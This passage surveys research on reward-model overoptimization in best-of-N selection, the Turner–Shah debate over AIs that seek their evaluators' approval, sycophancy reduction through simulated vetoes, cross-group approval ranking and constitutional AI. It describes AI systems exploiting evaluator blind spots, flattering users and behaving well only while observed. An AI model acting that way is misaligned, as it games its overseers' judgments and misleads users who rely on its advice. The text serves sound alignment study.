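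As N grows, the winners' true quality can change direction more than once if the judge makes several kinds of error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that it can do so as many times as true value does from the bottom of the judge's ranking to the top, but no more. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it changes direction at most once, which would make the best N easy to find, is therefore too simple for such a judge. The blind-spot judge produces one change of direction. But if one proposal in 100 million deserved a 12 and got it, the winners would start improving again once N was large enough to include such proposals.

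The same paper shows why tests at a small N are weak evidence about a larger N. At N = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1 per cent of the ranking, so the judge's accuracy there matters more than its accuracy elsewhere. A fault in the top fraction δ has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. No sample of answers can show that best-of-N is safe when N is larger than the sample.

Gui and colleagues looked for such faults in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest were correct less often than answers overall. One reward model did best when choosing from two answers (N = 2) and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, and lost between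 7.6 and 17.1 points. The researchers used half of the data to set a limit on N and the other half to test it. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad cases, but by less than 1 point across all 65. Choosing the best of 32 answers therefore seldom lowers accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, though 32 candidates is a weak search.

Both methods require a sample of answers whose true quality is known. For moral advice, developers would have to collect people's considered judgments, perhaps after full disclosure and a delay. If everyone they asked shared a blind spot, they would set the limit in the wrong place.

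Other methods try to work without true answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the top end of the scores for each question and uses it to decide how hard to search. This improved results on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the shape of the scores can't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on N would help and did no better than chance, although they could not test the full *Best-of-Tails* method.

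Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, and the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. On a test of school mathematics, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 per cent correct and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512, while the cautious version scored 81.1 per cent at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, ordinary best-of-N fell to 1.7 per cent and the cautious version to 11.0 per cent. The reward model was so poor on these problems that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer did better than either, at 22.1 per cent.

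This method would probably penalize an unusual moral argument designed to fool people, but it might not penalize a flattering reply, because flattery is typical of chatbots. It would also penalize a good idea that nobody had thought of before. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-N that provably removes this kind of failure, but warns of a related drawback, that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

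### Wanting the value or wanting the evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the trouble begins when developers build an AI whose goal is to get high evaluations. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. If the son cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work, fooling her serves his goal as well as real work does, so he has a reason to look for ways to do it. If he cares about working hard, he gains nothing by fooling her. He also has a reason to avoid fooling himself, because a plan that only looks like hard work would not give him what he wants.

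Turner accepted using evaluations to choose between a few plans. Someone with a free afternoon, for example, may think of three plans and pick the one that sounds most fun. That person is trying to have fun, not searching every possible plan for the one that sounds best. Turner also accepted rating an AI's behaviour during training. He thought rewards shape what a system comes to care about, which need not be the ratings themselves. But if the system does come to care about its ratings, developers need an evaluator it cannot fool, and Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train one able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

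Rohin Shah agreed that an AI with good values would avoid the problem, but asked how developers would give it those values. A mother, for example, might end up with a son who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. People who want an AI to value diamonds might reward it by mistake for producing pictures of diamonds, and it would then sincerely and competently pursue pictures instead. Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an AI safe, since something has to generate those plans, and they will not be random.

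Turner replied that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. People love their mothers for decades without a precise definition of love. If an AI is looking for a plan that its evaluator badly overrates, even one such plan among an astronomical number can be disastrous, but an AI with slightly odd values isn't looking for its own mistakes. Shah answered that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the AI can't exploit its remaining errors.

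Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the AI would decide for itself what counts as a mistake. If its idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, it may find a strange way to make huge numbers of things it considers diamonds. The programmer would think the AI had exploited a loophole, while the AI would think it had had a brilliant idea. They are still in conflict, and one can overlook this only by ignoring the programmer.

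Turner argues persuasively that a system whose goal is approval has a reason to find new blind spots, while one whose goal is fair treatment does not. But the second system would still have learned what fairness means from people. If its trainers ignored the interests of some group, it could ignore them too while pursuing fairness as it had learned it. Another participant in the discussion noted that people hold their values directly and still reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes with nobody trying to manipulate them. Turner accepted this and concluded that dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed.

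It is also hard to check which kind of system training has produced, because both can behave the same way under observation, just as both sons do their homework while their mother is watching. Shah expected debate and similar methods to help developers notice when an AI was learning a value slightly different from the one they wanted, so better judging would still matter under Turner's approach.

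### Asking for considered or shared approval

A social media company can change what its feed is optimized for without changing any AI's goals. It could ask people which posts they would like to see and rank by their answers instead of their clicks. This should show people fewer posts that they can't stop reading but wish they hadn't seen, or that they reply to only because they object. It would not correct errors that people endorse when asked. For example, attacks on political opponents stayed about as common when Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter feeds this way.

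Another difficulty is that people answer few surveys, so the company has to train a model to predict their answers for all the other posts. Ranking posts by those predictions again optimizes for an imperfect proxy.

Another option is to favour posts that people approve of across political divides. Suppose a feed serves two political groups of equal size. Post A has the approval of 95 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other, while post B has the approval of 60 per cent of each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, with 65 per cent to B's 60. Ranking by approval in the less favourable group puts B first, with 60 per cent to A's 35.

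X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. Its basic model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note.

Here μ is the overall average, i_user is how generous the rater is, and the two f terms place the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion that the system learns from past ratings. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the last term is positive. The system decides which notes to display using i_note, the support that remains after accounting for shared opinions. A note that only one side likes will usually have a low i_note, however many people on that side rate it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Stray and colleagues (2026) for AI models, in which the best answer to a contested political question is the one that wins the most approval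 across opposing groups.

Requiring cross-group approval makes it harder to exploit one side's hostility to the other, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides share, such as judging a killing less harshly when the killer uses a trapdoor instead of their hands. It may also reward attacks on a third group that both sides dislike, and it can hide views that are right but divisive. In the United States of the 1850s, a feed that required approval from both slaveholders and abolitionists would have hidden most arguments for abolition.

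### Giving the people affected a veto

In a family quarrel, the relevant perspectives are those of the people involved rather than those of political groups. For such cases, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use pluralistic preference optimization. A model imagines the people its advice could affect, and training favours answers that none of them, including the imagined user, would veto. Unlike the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, this method does not require anyone to know the correct answer.

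The method greatly reduced how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault. When users said they intended to do something harmful, the original model endorsed the intention in 34.4 per cent of the replies that took a clear side, and the trained model did so in 3.4 per cent. On general requests for advice, the average gap between the models' endorsement rate and people's fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The training data made for the small model also worked on a model four times its size.

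Training a model to stay neutral was much less effective. On the harmful statements, the neutral model took a clear side in 0.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 85.5 per cent for the model trained with vetoes. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not discuss the cheating. The model trained with vetoes called it a betrayal of trust and told the user to be honest with her.

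Although the model improved with training, it also more often blamed Reddit writers whom readers had cleared. On the paired stories, however, it blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its remaining errors there did not lean strongly toward blaming or clearing.

The method would miss several kinds of blind spot. The model labels each answer as endorsing or criticizing the user, and each imagined person accepts or vetoes that label without reacting to the full wording. An answer that criticized the user in one sentence and flattered them in the next five could pass. The same model also plays every part, so if it is wrong about how the user's sister sees the quarrel, the sister it simulates will be wrong in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that the simulations may reflect stereotypes and cultural biases, and that the Reddit verdicts they used as a standard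 do not represent all cultures. Finally, the model keeps only the three people it rates as most relevant. Anyone it leaves out has no veto, and that could include people not yet born.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also replace case-by-case approval with rules that people write in advance. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answers a request, criticizes its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. An AI judge then compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that fits the principles better, and a reward model learns from those choices. The original version still used human ratings to judge helpfulness, but used the principles instead to judge harm.

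People can write principles calmly, publish them and argue about them, which they cannot do with thousands of split-second ratings. A principle such as "consider how this looks to the other person" also applies whichever person in a quarrel is asking. Using principles should therefore help with errors that come from haste, wording or wanting to please the user.

Written principles have so far not been enough to stop social sycophancy. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, written constitutions have tended to focus on preventing dangerous behaviour. Principles can also introduce errors, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with the AI-written grading instructions for "social harmony". And once a model trains on an AI judge's reading of a principle, that reading becomes a proxy for the principle, and the model may find answers that satisfy the wording but miss its purpose.

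The blind spots most likely to survive are those of the people who write the principles. Slaveholders could have written a constitution that promised fairness to "all concerned" without counting the people they enslaved. A principle may also go wrong only in extreme cases, as "maximize total wellbeing" does if Parfit's repugnant conclusion really is repugnant. Developers can revise a principle when it leads to a terrible conclusion, much as Rawls recommended, but they would have to rely on their own reaction to the case, which may itself be mistaken.
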